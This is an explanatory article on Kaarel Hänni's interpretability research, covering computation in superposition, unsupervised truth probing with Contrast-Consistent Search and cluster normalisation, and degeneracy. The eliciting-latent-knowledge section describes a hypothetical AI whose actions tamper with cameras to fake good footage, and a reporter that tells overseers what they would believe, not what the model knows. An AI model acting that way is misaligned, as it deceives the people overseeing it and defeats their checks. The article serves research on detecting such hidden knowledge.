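# Kaarel Hänni on computation in superposition, unsupervised probing and the difficulty of alignment

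## Kaarel Hänni's research and the ideas it starts from

Kaarel Hänni is an AI alignment researcher who has worked on the mathematics of how neural networks store and process information, and on the philosophical question of whether alignment is the kind of problem that has a solution. The AI Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, defines AI alignment as the task of ensuring that powerful AI systems fit human values and interests. The worry is that a capable enough system, built without enough understanding, would optimise for something its makers never intended.

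Most of Hänni's technical work is in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a trained network's internals which algorithm it runs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe it as the study of the inner workings of large language models. The hope for alignment was that researchers who could list everything a network represents might rule out whole kinds of behaviour, such as deliberate deception, including kinds that nobody had thought to test for. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, argued for this approach in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They expected the list to include deception, since a model of the world has to represent bad behaviour too, but they hoped to show that certain computations don't use that representation.

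### From probing to philosophy

Hänni has posted under the name Kaarel since February 2022 on LessWrong, a forum for writing about reasoning and AI. The posts from that first year were already philosophical. One was about passing on a degree of belief without the evidence for it, and another was a primer on caring. Hänni began working on interpretability in the winter 2022 round of SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, as the theorist on a small team with Walter Laurito, Kay Kozaronek and Georgios Kaklamanos.

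In a February 2023 post for that team and two collaborators, Alex Mennen and June Ku, Hänni proposed finding concepts inside a network by the relations they have to satisfy. The researcher writes down these relations (for example, if a statement is true, its negation is false) and then searches the network for something that satisfies them. The method doesn't require the right answers in advance, which matters for questions where people don't have them. The post set out a framework and a list of experiments, most of which the team had not yet run. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), by Laurito, Maiya, Dhimoïla, Yeung and Hänni, later gave a way to keep irrelevant patterns from misleading such a search.

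The theoretical work began as private notes. In January 2024, Hänni, Jake Mendel and Dmitry Vaintrob posted about four months' worth of them as *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, partly to save other people from repeating the work. Lawrence Chan then joined them to expand the first part into a paper, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), in which the four proved that a network can compute many more things than it has neurons. They presented it that summer at the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML, a large machine learning conference. The paper lists Hänni's affiliations as Cadenza Labs and Caltech, and Mendel's as Apollo Research. Cadenza and Apollo are both AI safety organisations. Hänni also worked with others on degeneracy, the freedom to change a network's parameters without changing its behaviour on the data.

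Hänni returned to philosophy gradually, and the shift is already visible in the technical posts. In February 2024, *a starting point for making sense of task structure* gave several reasons for working out how models split a task into subtasks, including that the answer "would tell us something about thinking". Hänni's *An Advent of Thought* (2025) is about thinking itself and argues that alignment is an endless task. Hänni has since made public a repository of notes from 2023 to 2026, where interpretability is one of many headings, along with ethics, metaphysics and the philosophy of science. The repository also holds slides from talks at the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar and at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

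### What one neuron computes

A neural network, in the simple form that matters here, is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list, with one neuron responsible for each number in the output. The neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. In Hänni's models that function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Writing W for the table of all the weights in a layer and b for its list of biases, the whole layer computes

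a = ReLU(Wx + b)

The output a is the list of numbers that the layer produces for the input x, called its activations. Training sets the weights and biases, so nobody knows at first what a given neuron is for.

A single neuron can compute the logical operation AND. Suppose its two inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1, both have weight 1, and the bias is −1, so that the neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The sum inside the ReLU is −1 if both inputs are 0, 0 if exactly one is 1, and 1 if both are 1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. In the January 2024 post's example from vision, x1 stands for "wheels at the bottom of the image" and x2 for "windows at the top", which makes the neuron a crude car detector. A neuron needs ReLU or a similar nonlinear function to compute AND, because a weighted sum plus a constant that is 0 whenever at least one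 input is 0 must also be 0 when both are 1.

"Wheels at the bottom" is an example of a feature, a property of the input that a network represents. Most features here are yes-or-no properties, with the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. The concept has no firm definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions but did not commit to one, and Hänni admitted in the 2023 post to not knowing what features are.

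What much of the field does share is a guess about how networks store them, namely as directions. Picture the activations as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Each feature k has a vector φk in that space, and the activations are the sum of the vectors of whichever features are present:

a(x) = f1(x) φ1 + f2(x) φ2 + … + fm(x) φm

where fk(x) is 1 if the input x has feature k and 0 if not. The best-known evidence comes from networks that turn words into vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

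If features are directions, a linear probe can detect them. A linear probe is a function r · a + c, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A researcher fits the coefficients so that the result is high when the feature is present and low when it is absent. Fitting usually requires labelled examples, such as a thousand pictures that someone has sorted into "wheels" and "no wheels". In 2023, Hänni proposed fitting probes without labels.

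### Three features in a plane

A network would be easiest to interpret if each feature had its own neuron. Some image networks partly fit this description, with neurons that detect curves or the heads of dogs. But many neurons are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, and Elhage and colleagues reported in 2022 that neurons responding to just one feature seemed to be rare in large language models.

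Chris Olah and colleagues had offered an explanation in 2020, the superposition hypothesis. Suppose a network would do better on its task with many more features than it has neurons. It cannot give each feature its own neuron, or even its own direction at right angles to all the others, because a space of d dimensions has room for only d such directions. But it can use directions that are nearly at right angles. Each feature then spreads over many neurons, and each neuron responds to a jumble of features.

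The smallest interesting case fits on paper. A plane has two dimensions. Put three features in it, as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

φ1 = (1, 0), φ2 = (−1/2, √3/2), φ3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

We read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its arrow, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and the dot product of any two different arrows is −1/2. So when only feature 1 is active, its reading is correctly 1, but features 2 and 3 both read −1/2 instead of 0. The error that one active feature adds to the reading of another is called interference.

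| Active features | Readings of 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When at most one feature is active, ReLU removes the negative errors and every reading is exact. When two are active, both are read at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, so the input can't be distinguished from one with no active features.

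Superposition is useful when features are sparse, that is, when only a few of them are active on any one input. Suppose that each of the three features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more are then active together on only about 0.7% of inputs, and the triangle's average squared error, summed over the three features, is about 0.004. Storing two features perfectly and making a constant guess at the third gives an error of about 0.048, twelve times as much. If each feature is instead active half the time, the triangle's error rises to 0.56, while the error from dropping the third feature is only 0.25.

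High-dimensional spaces have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than the plane does. For any fixed tolerance, the number grows exponentially with the dimension, and directions picked at random are usually close enough to perpendicular. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions have a dot product of around 1/100, positive or negative. If ten other features are active, their errors partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.03, far too little to confuse a 0 with a 1. With 2,500 active, the typical error is about 0.5, and the reading is close to useless. So sparsity still matters, but quite a lot of features can be active at once.

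### The 2022 toy models

None of this arithmetic shows that networks learn to use superposition. Elhage and colleagues set out to demonstrate that they do, and knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration. The obstacle with a real network is that nobody has the true list of its features to check against. They therefore made artificial data with features that they had chosen themselves. Each input was a list of n numbers, and each number was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover the original:

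h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The columns of W are the feature directions, so one can check for superposition by looking at the angles between them. Training penalised errors on some features more than others, to mimic how some features matter more.

In one experiment the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions. A version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen. The version with the ReLU did the same when the features were dense, but on sparser data it began to store extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Two features can share an axis this way because the ReLU removes the negative reading that each causes in the other, but the network loses the inputs where both are present. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the directions formed pairs, triangles,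 tetrahedra and pentagons as the sparsity varied. The triangle worked out above is the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane.

Elhage and colleagues explained the results by two opposing effects. Storing another feature lowers the error on inputs where that feature occurs, but it also adds interference. Sparsity reduces the interference without reducing the benefit. A small change in sparsity or importance could abruptly move a feature from absent to stored. As superposition formed, the toy networks also became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes.

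Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that the geometry would. Later work has kept the general picture. The Kempner Institute's *Into the Rabbit Hull*, on large vision models, describes features as nearly perpendicular directions that are active in limited contexts. Adler and Shavit write in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that people increasingly see superposition as key to the efficiency of large models. The most disputed part is the idea that a network represents each feature as a single direction. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argue that networks often represent concepts as curved, multidimensional shapes, which tools that look only for single directions will capture badly.

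The more important gap for Hänni's purposes was that most of the toy models only store features and reproduce them. Elhage and colleagues did train one network to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features with only 40 neurons, and on sparse data it computed a useful approximation in superposition. But taking an absolute value treats each feature separately, while a car detector has to combine two features.

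## Computing with more features than neurons

Giving every pair of features its own AND neuron soon makes a layer impractically wide, since 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. In January 2024, Hänni, Mendel and Vaintrob described a way to compute all of these ANDs with far fewer neurons, provided few features are active at once and small errors are acceptable. They first had to define what it means to compute a feature, because the usual definition is too weak.

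### What counts as computed

The usual definition is linear separability. A feature f is linearly separable in the activations a if some weighted sum r · a is always lower when the feature is absent than when it is present:

r · a(x) < r · a(x′) whenever f(x) = 0 and f(x′) = 1

The gap between the two sides can be arbitrarily small, so the next layer may be unable to compute the AND of two features accurately. In an example from Hänni and colleagues, the activations are two numbers, x1 and x2, between −1 and 1. Feature 1 is "x1 is positive" and feature 2 is "x2 is positive", so both are linearly separable. Their AND is 1 at (0.001, 1) and 0 at (−0.001, 1), although these points are only 0.002 apart. A layer with fixed weights can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, so its outputs at two such points will be nearly the same if the points are close enough. Therefore, no layer can give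 a reading near 1 wherever both features are present and near 0 everywhere else.

The appendix to their 2024 paper makes the stronger claim that no layer can make the AND linearly separable in this example. This overstates the problem, because ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) equals the smaller of x1 and x2, which is positive exactly when both are. But this value can also be arbitrarily close to zero, so the problem moves to the next layer.

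Hänni and colleagues therefore ask for accuracy. Features f1, …, fm are ε-linearly represented if each has a vector rk such that

|rk · a(x) − fk(x)| < ε for every input x

where the reading may also include a constant. Under this definition one neuron can compute an AND, as ReLU(r1 · a + r2 · a − 1). The two readings together are off by less than 2ε, and so is the output.

Hänni, Mendel and Vaintrob pointed out that a linear function can compute the AND of two features with an error ε of 1/4. The sum (x1 + x2)/2 − 1/4 gives −1/4, 1/4 or 3/4 when zero, one or two features are active, and the right answers are 0, 0 and 1. No linear function does better. But this reading is useless for building larger computations. If you add the reading for x1 and x2 to the one for x3 and x4, you get (x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 1)/2, which doesn't depend on how the four were paired. The purpose of the nonlinear layer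 is to bring the error well below 1/4.

The 2022 toy models use a third definition, which the paper calls ReLU-linear representation. It puts a ReLU after each reading and limits the average squared error, summed over all features. The triangle of three features meets this standard because the ReLU removes its readings of −1/2. With many features, though, a worthless answer can have a lower squared error than a useful one. Suppose exactly one of the 499,500 ANDs is true. Answering 0 to all of them gives a squared error of 1, while being off by 0.01 on every one gives about 50, even though the second answer makes it obvious which AND is true.

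### All the pairs at once

In the simplest version of the construction, each feature has its own input, which is 0 or 1. Each input connects to each neuron independently with probability p. Every connection has weight 1, and every neuron has bias −1. A neuron's output is one less than the number of active features connected to it, or 0 if none is active, so it fires when at least two are active.

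A single neuron's output is ambiguous, since any two of the features connected to it could have made it fire. One can read the AND of two particular features by averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. When both features are active, all these neurons fire. Otherwise, one of them fires only if it is also connected to other active features.

With 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.1, each neuron is connected to about 100 features, and each pair of features shares about 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100 neurons.

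| Active features | Outputs of the 100 shared neurons | Typical reading |
|---|---|---|
| one of the pair | all 0 | 0 |
| two outside features | about 1 outputs 1 | 0.01 |
| one of the pair, one outside feature | about 10 output 1 | 0.1 |
| both of the pair | all 1 | 1 |
| both of the pair, one outside feature | about 90 output 1, about 10 output 2 | 1.1 |

The layer computes about fifty ANDs per neuron. Its errors can only raise a reading, so a true AND never reads below 1. But the errors add up. When only one feature of a pair is active, along with five features outside the pair, the typical reading is already 0.5 instead of 0.

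These are typical values, but an ε-linear representation has to hold for every input. An outside feature connects to ten of the hundred shared neurons on average, but the connections are random, so some features will connect to many more. There are nearly 500 million ways to pick a pair and an outside feature, and by a rough calculation the worst one gives a reading of about a third instead of 0.1.

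To control the worst case, Hänni and colleagues set p to log²m/√d, where m is the number of features and d the number of neurons. Each pair then shares about log⁴m neurons, enough that very probably no pair has a badly unlucky overlap. The required width is about log⁸m/ε², which for a fixed ε grows far more slowly than m. But the width is still large at realistic sizes. For 1,000 features, log⁸m alone is about five million, ten times the number of ANDs. The example above needs only 10,000 neurons because it accepts a larger worst-case error.

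### Inputs in superposition

In a real network, the inputs to a layer may themselves be in superposition. The layer can still use the same connections if it first reads each feature from the incoming activations. These readings are linear, so the layer's weights can include them. The difficulty is that the readings for inactive features are no longer exactly 0.

With random directions in d dimensions, each reading has an error of around 1/√d, positive or negative. Ignoring logarithms, a neuron adds up the readings of m/√d features, so its total error is around √m/d^(3/4). This is small when m is well below d^(3/2), or equivalently when d is well above m^(2/3). For 10,000 neurons, that allows up to about a million features.

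This reasoning accounts for the m^(2/3) neurons in the paper's abstract. The theorem in the body gives a different width, √m/ε². The appendix with the full proofs resolves only part of the discrepancy. There, m is the number of AND gates, and the proof keeps only √m input features and computes the AND of every pair. So √m would make sense as a width if m counted outputs, but the corollary as printed takes the square root of the number of inputs. Adler and Shavit read the result as m′^(2/3) neurons for m′ outputs. That reading also fits the paper's theorem on deep circuits, so m′^(2/3) is the safer figure to quote.

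Hänni found an argument that a single randomly initialised layer, with normally distributed weights and no bias, already represents the AND of every pair of features. To read the AND of two features, you add the outputs of the neurons where their weights have the same sign and subtract the outputs of those where the signs differ. If only one feature is active, the two groups have equal outputs on average and cancel. If both are active, their weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. Because ReLU sets negative totals to zero, the first group then has the larger average output, and the difference, suitably scaled, gives the AND.

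The error is about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The paper extends the argument to inputs in superposition, as long as the number of features is at most polynomial in d. A network may therefore have all these ANDs before training starts, and training would only have to learn to read out the useful ones. In an early experiment with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, the team got similarly small errors whether they trained the first layer or froze it at random values. They considered this weak evidence because they didn't yet know how small an error should count as success.

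### Deep circuits

The m^(2/3) matters when layers are stacked. A boolean circuit is a series of layers of simple logical gates, and a network could in principle imitate it one layer at a time. But errors would carry over from each layer to the next and could grow exponentially.

Hänni and colleagues put an error-correcting layer between every two computing layers. It copies each feature to a random set of neurons with weights of +1 or −1, so that without errors every neuron would hold a whole number. A staircase-shaped function built from ReLUs then rounds each value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, which removes any error below 1/3. Rounding can fail if interference adds up to more than 1/3, or if three or more active features are copied to the same neuron, but sparsity makes such collisions rare and a large enough width keeps the interference low.

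For a circuit with m gates per layer and L layers, the resulting network has width about m^(2/3)s² and depth 2L, where s is the largest number of features active at once. It works on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which at most s features are active in every layer of the circuit.

### What it suggests about real networks

Sam Marks reported in 2024 that linear probes could detect the XORs of arbitrary pairs of features in language models. The XOR of two features is present when exactly one of them is, as when a text is in French or about cooking, but not both. This would be an odd thing for a language model to keep track of, but the random-network result offers an explanation. The XOR of features f1 and f2 equals f1 + f2 − 2(f1 AND f2), so if a layer happens to represent the features and all their ANDs accurately, a probe can read any XOR too, even if nothing later in the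 network uses it.

Finding a feature with a probe is poor evidence that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues think this is true even for a direction that explains, say, 80% of the variance. They also worry that the model may not use some of the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite the model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a long list. The same caution applies to probes fitted without labels, such as Contrast-Consistent Search.

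The other suggestion is that networks computing in superposition should correct small errors. If they do, changing the activations should barely affect the output until the change is too large to correct. Stefan Heimersheim and Mendel found this pattern in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Hänni and colleagues reasonably call this only weak evidence, since a network could behave this way for other reasons.

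They also acknowledge that their theory is asymptotic and covers only yes-or-no features, while real networks may well have many-valued or continuous features. The theory requires sparse features, and they consider it open whether a significant fraction of real features are sparse. They add that their whole perspective "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

### Bounds, and what training finds

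Bushnaq and Mendel, at Apollo Research, moved from single gates to whole networks and showed how to fit many small networks into one large one if only a few run at a time. How many fit depends on their total number of parameters rather than neurons. They later corrected some of the mathematics, but this conclusion changed little.

Adler and Shavit proved the first lower bounds. Suppose a network must be able to compute any chosen list of m′ pairwise ANDs, depending on its parameters. Different lists need different parameters, and there are so many lists that describing one takes at least about m′ log m′ bits. A layer of n neurons has about n² parameters, so with a fixed number of bits per parameter, n must be at least about √(m′ log m′). This means n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, although they could store exponentially many. For inputs with a small, fixed number of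 active features, Adler and Shavit also built a network that makes no errors and comes close to the bound.

The January 2024 construction beats this bound. Adler and Shavit attribute this to an easier task, in which the inputs and outputs are not in superposition. The construction also computes every pair, so its parameters don't have to encode which pairs to compute.

In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later analyzed the gap between typical and worst-case errors more exactly. They calculated how many dimensions a stored vector needs for separate threshold units to read every pairwise AND from it. When k of m features are active and k grows slowly compared with m, making the expected number of errors vanish takes about 4k log m dimensions with the best choice of bias. Getting every answer right with high probability takes only half as many, because errors come in clusters.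 An unlucky reading of one feature spoils many of its pairs at once, so these rare cases can dominate the expected number of errors.

It is less clear whether training finds such circuits. Adler and Shavit report that a technique from their construction also appears in toy networks trained in the ordinary way. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a small network on the pairwise-AND task and found dense circuits, unlike the sparse ones built by hand. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* re-examined an earlier toy model that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, and traced its whole advantage to noise in the training labels.

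### The 2026 evidence on neurons

In the example with 1,000 features, each neuron is connected to about 100 unrelated features and contributes to the readings of about 4,950 pairs, so studying one neuron alone would be nearly pointless. Hänni and colleagues therefore expected that networks relying heavily on superposition would have few sparse features confined to one neuron, or even to a small group of neurons.

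Late in 2026 several groups reported neurons that are much easier to understand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons of InceptionV1, an early image network. He blames weak tools and the network's architecture, which made the later layers overflow. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, compared with 99 to 100% in networks with newer architectures but the same size and training data. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

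Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the same name, John, in two contexts that have little in common: text about who wrote the fourth Gospel and text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons do as well as sparse autoencoders at describing a model's computations with few parts.

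How few neurons are needed is disputed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the active parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. The LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

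This evidence makes it less likely that trained networks look like the random construction, in which every neuron is used for thousands of unrelated pairs. It isn't decisive, because a search for recognisable concepts could miss thousands of tiny contributions that mostly cancel. The theorems hold either way, because they are about what a layer of a given width can compute, whatever training produces.

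A network with readable neurons can still have superposition. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons across its 32 layers, and at each position in the text they all add their outputs to the same list of 4,096 numbers. Those outputs can't all be at right angles, so they still interfere with each other when later layers read them. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts remain spread across neurons, since making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many of them. They found this by switching neurons off, which shows whether the model uses them, something that probes for XORs can't show.

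## Removing what misleads an interpreter of a network

A researcher searching for one feature of a network may find a more prominent one instead, and some of the weights they try to interpret may not affect the network's output. Hänni worked with others on both problems in 2023 and 2024, starting with how to find the knowledge stored in a language model.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show after a series of actions. People use it to choose actions that lead to good-looking footage. But some actions tamper with the cameras, so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The footage won't reveal the tampering, but the model may well represent it, since this helps it predict the footage. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to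 report such facts.

One could train a reporter, an extra component that answers questions about the model's internal state, on cases where people know the answers. But two kinds of reporter can get all of these right. A direct translator states what the model knows, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares which one training produces to a coin flip. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, but gives the counterexample that a human simulator could use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers and pick any world that fits the footage.

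Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided human answers altogether. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts from contrast pairs. It takes a film review, for example, and adds "positive" as the answer in one version and "negative" in the other. A linear probe reads the model's activations for each version, and a further function squeezes its output into a probability that the version is true. Call these probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. CCS fits the probe by minimising the average over all pairs of

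loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is near 0. For answers of 0.9 and 0.2, the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything would have zero loss without the second term, but has a loss of 0.25 with it.

The loss is zero whether the probe gives the "positive" and "negative" versions 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, so it doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate. They also had to stop the probe from simply detecting the last word, so they subtracted the average activations of all the "positive" versions from those of each "positive" version, and did the same for the "negative" ones.

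Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The result closest to the aims of ELK came from UnifiedQA. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy stayed above 82%. Such prompts did not mislead most of the other models.

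### Searching by shape

Hänni's *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape* (2023) treats CCS as one case of a general method and compares it to Ramsification, a philosophical technique for giving meaning to a theory's new terms. Suppose someone tells you that electrons have charge, that things with charge tickle you and that electrons cause lightning. You then choose whatever meanings for "electron" and "charge" make these statements as true as possible. Contrived meanings may fit just as well as the natural ones. To avoid this, the paper suggests considering only features that a network has learned, since those are at least useful for something.

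The post applied the idea to many concepts other than truth. In a network that plans, the value of the present situation should equal the value of the best option considered. In a network that predicts a physical system, energy should stay constant over time but differ between systems. Preferences were harder to identify by looking for a feature that satisfies the axioms of rational choice because, as Hänni pointed out, the expected value of any quantity would satisfy them too.

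Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that CCS has the same weakness. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", a probe has zero loss if it outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express this rule or that fitting will find it, so they also ran experiments.

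In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review and gave the reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and many CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In another experiment, each prompt included the randomly chosen opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They also found that CCS mostly agreed with a method that ignores consistency and takes the direction in which the pairs differ most. This suggests that the consistency condition had little effect on which direction CCS found.

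"Banana" can mislead the probe even though both versions of the pair contain it. Laurito and colleagues explained this with combined features like the XORs that Sam Marks found in language models. If the model represents "the answer is 'positive' XOR the text contains 'Banana'", this feature always differs between the two versions, and the sign of the difference depends on whether the text contains "Banana".

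### Cluster normalisation

The remedy proposed by Laurito, Hänni and their co-authors has five steps:

1. Record the model's activations for both versions of every pair.
2. Average the two versions. One is true and the other false, so the effect of truth should cancel, but the added word is in both and remains.
3. Group the pairs with similar averages, using a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of groups itself.
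4. Within each group, subtract the mean of the "positive" versions from each of them and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "negative" versions.
5. Fit CCS or another unsupervised probe to the result.

A two-dimensional example shows what the subtraction does. For each pair, the difference is the activations of the "positive" version minus those of the "negative" one. Suppose its first coordinate is +1 if the review really is positive and −1 if it isn't, its second is +3 for "Banana" and −3 for "Shed", and all four combinations are equally common.

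| Review and word | Difference | After subtracting the cluster's mean |
|---|---|---|
| positive, Banana | (1, 3) | (1, 0) |
| negative, Banana | (−1, 3) | (−1, 0) |
| positive, Shed | (1, −3) | (1, 0) |
| negative, Shed | (−1, −3) | (−1, 0) |

The mean over all the pairs is (0, 0), so the original normalisation changes nothing. The variance is 9 along the second coordinate and 1 along the first, so a probe along the direction of greatest variance will detect the word. The "Banana" cluster has mean (0, 3) and the "Shed" cluster has mean (0, −3). Subtracting each cluster's mean from its own points removes the difference between the words and leaves only the first coordinate, which encodes truth.

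This works because each cluster has as many positive reviews as negative ones. If 90% of the "Banana" reviews are positive and 90% of the "Shed" reviews are negative, the cluster means are (0.8, 3) and (−0.8, −3), and subtracting them removes much of the truth signal. Its variance drops from 1 to 0.36, so another distraction with a variance of 0.5 would now have the larger variance. If every "Banana" review is positive and every "Shed" review is negative, the subtraction removes the truth signal entirely. An uneven split could easily occur in natural data, for instance if the algorithm groups films by genre and critics dislike one genre. Laurito and colleagues assumed an even split in their derivation and added their distractions at random, so their experiments don't test the uneven case.

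The method also does not remove features that combine the word with truth, such as "true XOR Banana". The mean difference of such a feature is zero in a balanced cluster, so the method has nothing to subtract. A probe that tracked the feature would classify reviews with one word correctly and reviews with the other incorrectly.

Laurito and colleagues tested six models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used IMDb film reviews to test the distractions and CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements, to test the effect of wording. Their main results are for Mistral-7B. The "top-direction" probe in the table uses the direction in which the pairs differ most.

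| Test | Probe | Original normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | top-direction | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | top-direction | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Statements, plain prompt | CCS | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| Statements, "professor" prompt | CCS | 76% | 76% | 81% |

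Cluster normalisation clearly helps against random words, and the other models mostly showed the same pattern. The gain was smaller on average against Alice's opinion, and Phi-2 did worse with normalisation. The probes were not always better than asking the model directly. Mistral-7B got 86% when asked about reviews without a random word, but only 59% when the prompt included Alice's opinion.

Laurito and colleagues tried to repeat the Chinchilla experiments on Mistral-7B, but couldn't reproduce the one in which the prompt only implied Alice's opinion by showing her refuse to name companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla had followed her opinion, but none did on Mistral-7B. Their best guess is that the smaller model doesn't represent her opinion as clearly. If so, the problem may get worse as models improve.

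The last two rows of the table concern a different problem, the effect of the prompt. The "professor" prompt introduces the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith, and this alone raised the accuracy of CCS by about ten points, with or without clustering. The probe trained with labels stayed at 81%, so the information was present under both prompts but was easier to find with CCS under the professor prompt. Laurito and colleagues say that their method doesn't separate what a model knows from what it simulates a character as knowing.

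This is the human simulator again, and it is harder to remove than a stray word like "Banana". A simulated person's beliefs are also consistent and confident, so they can satisfy any condition that the model's own beliefs satisfy. Burns had hoped that a model would have only a few such truth-like features, which researchers could then check one by one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Adding more rules of logic, as Hänni proposed in 2023, would exclude a feature that tracks the word "Banana", but not one that tracks the beliefs of a simulated professor who reasons logically.

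Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* warns that if a model doesn't represent truth as a single direction, it could be impossible to steer the model with a "truthfulness" direction. A linear probe relies on a similar assumption. So even with the distractions gone, unsupervised probing may be looking for a direction when truth is represented some other way, and it still lacks a way to tell whose beliefs it has found.

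### Parameters that make no difference

Researchers who study the weights themselves face another problem, degeneracy. If you triple the weights going into a ReLU neuron, along with its bias, and divide the weights coming out by three, the network behaves exactly as before. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argued that this freedom to change weights without changing behavior hides the structure of a network's computation. Hänni contributed to the ideas. The paper identifies three sources of degeneracy but doesn't claim they are the only ones.

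One is a fixed linear relation between activations. Suppose that on all the data, the second neuron in a layer is exactly twice as active as the first, so f2 = 2f1. Let the weights into the next layer be

W = [1, 2; 3, −1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The two neurons in the next layer receive f1 + 2f2 = 5f1 and 3f1 − f2 = f1. But they would receive the same from [5, 0; 1, 0], which ignores the second neuron, or from [1, 2; −1, 1]. In W, the weight of −1 suggests that f2 suppresses the second output. In the last matrix f2 seems to increase it. Since 2f1 − f2 is always zero, you can add any multiple of (2, −1) to either row. The matrix has four parameters, but only two of them matter.

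The relation might fail on new data, and then the three matrices would behave differently. Bushnaq and colleagues answer that training usually penalises large weights, which favours the matrix whose output is unaffected by departures from the relation, here [1, 2; 0.2, 0.4].

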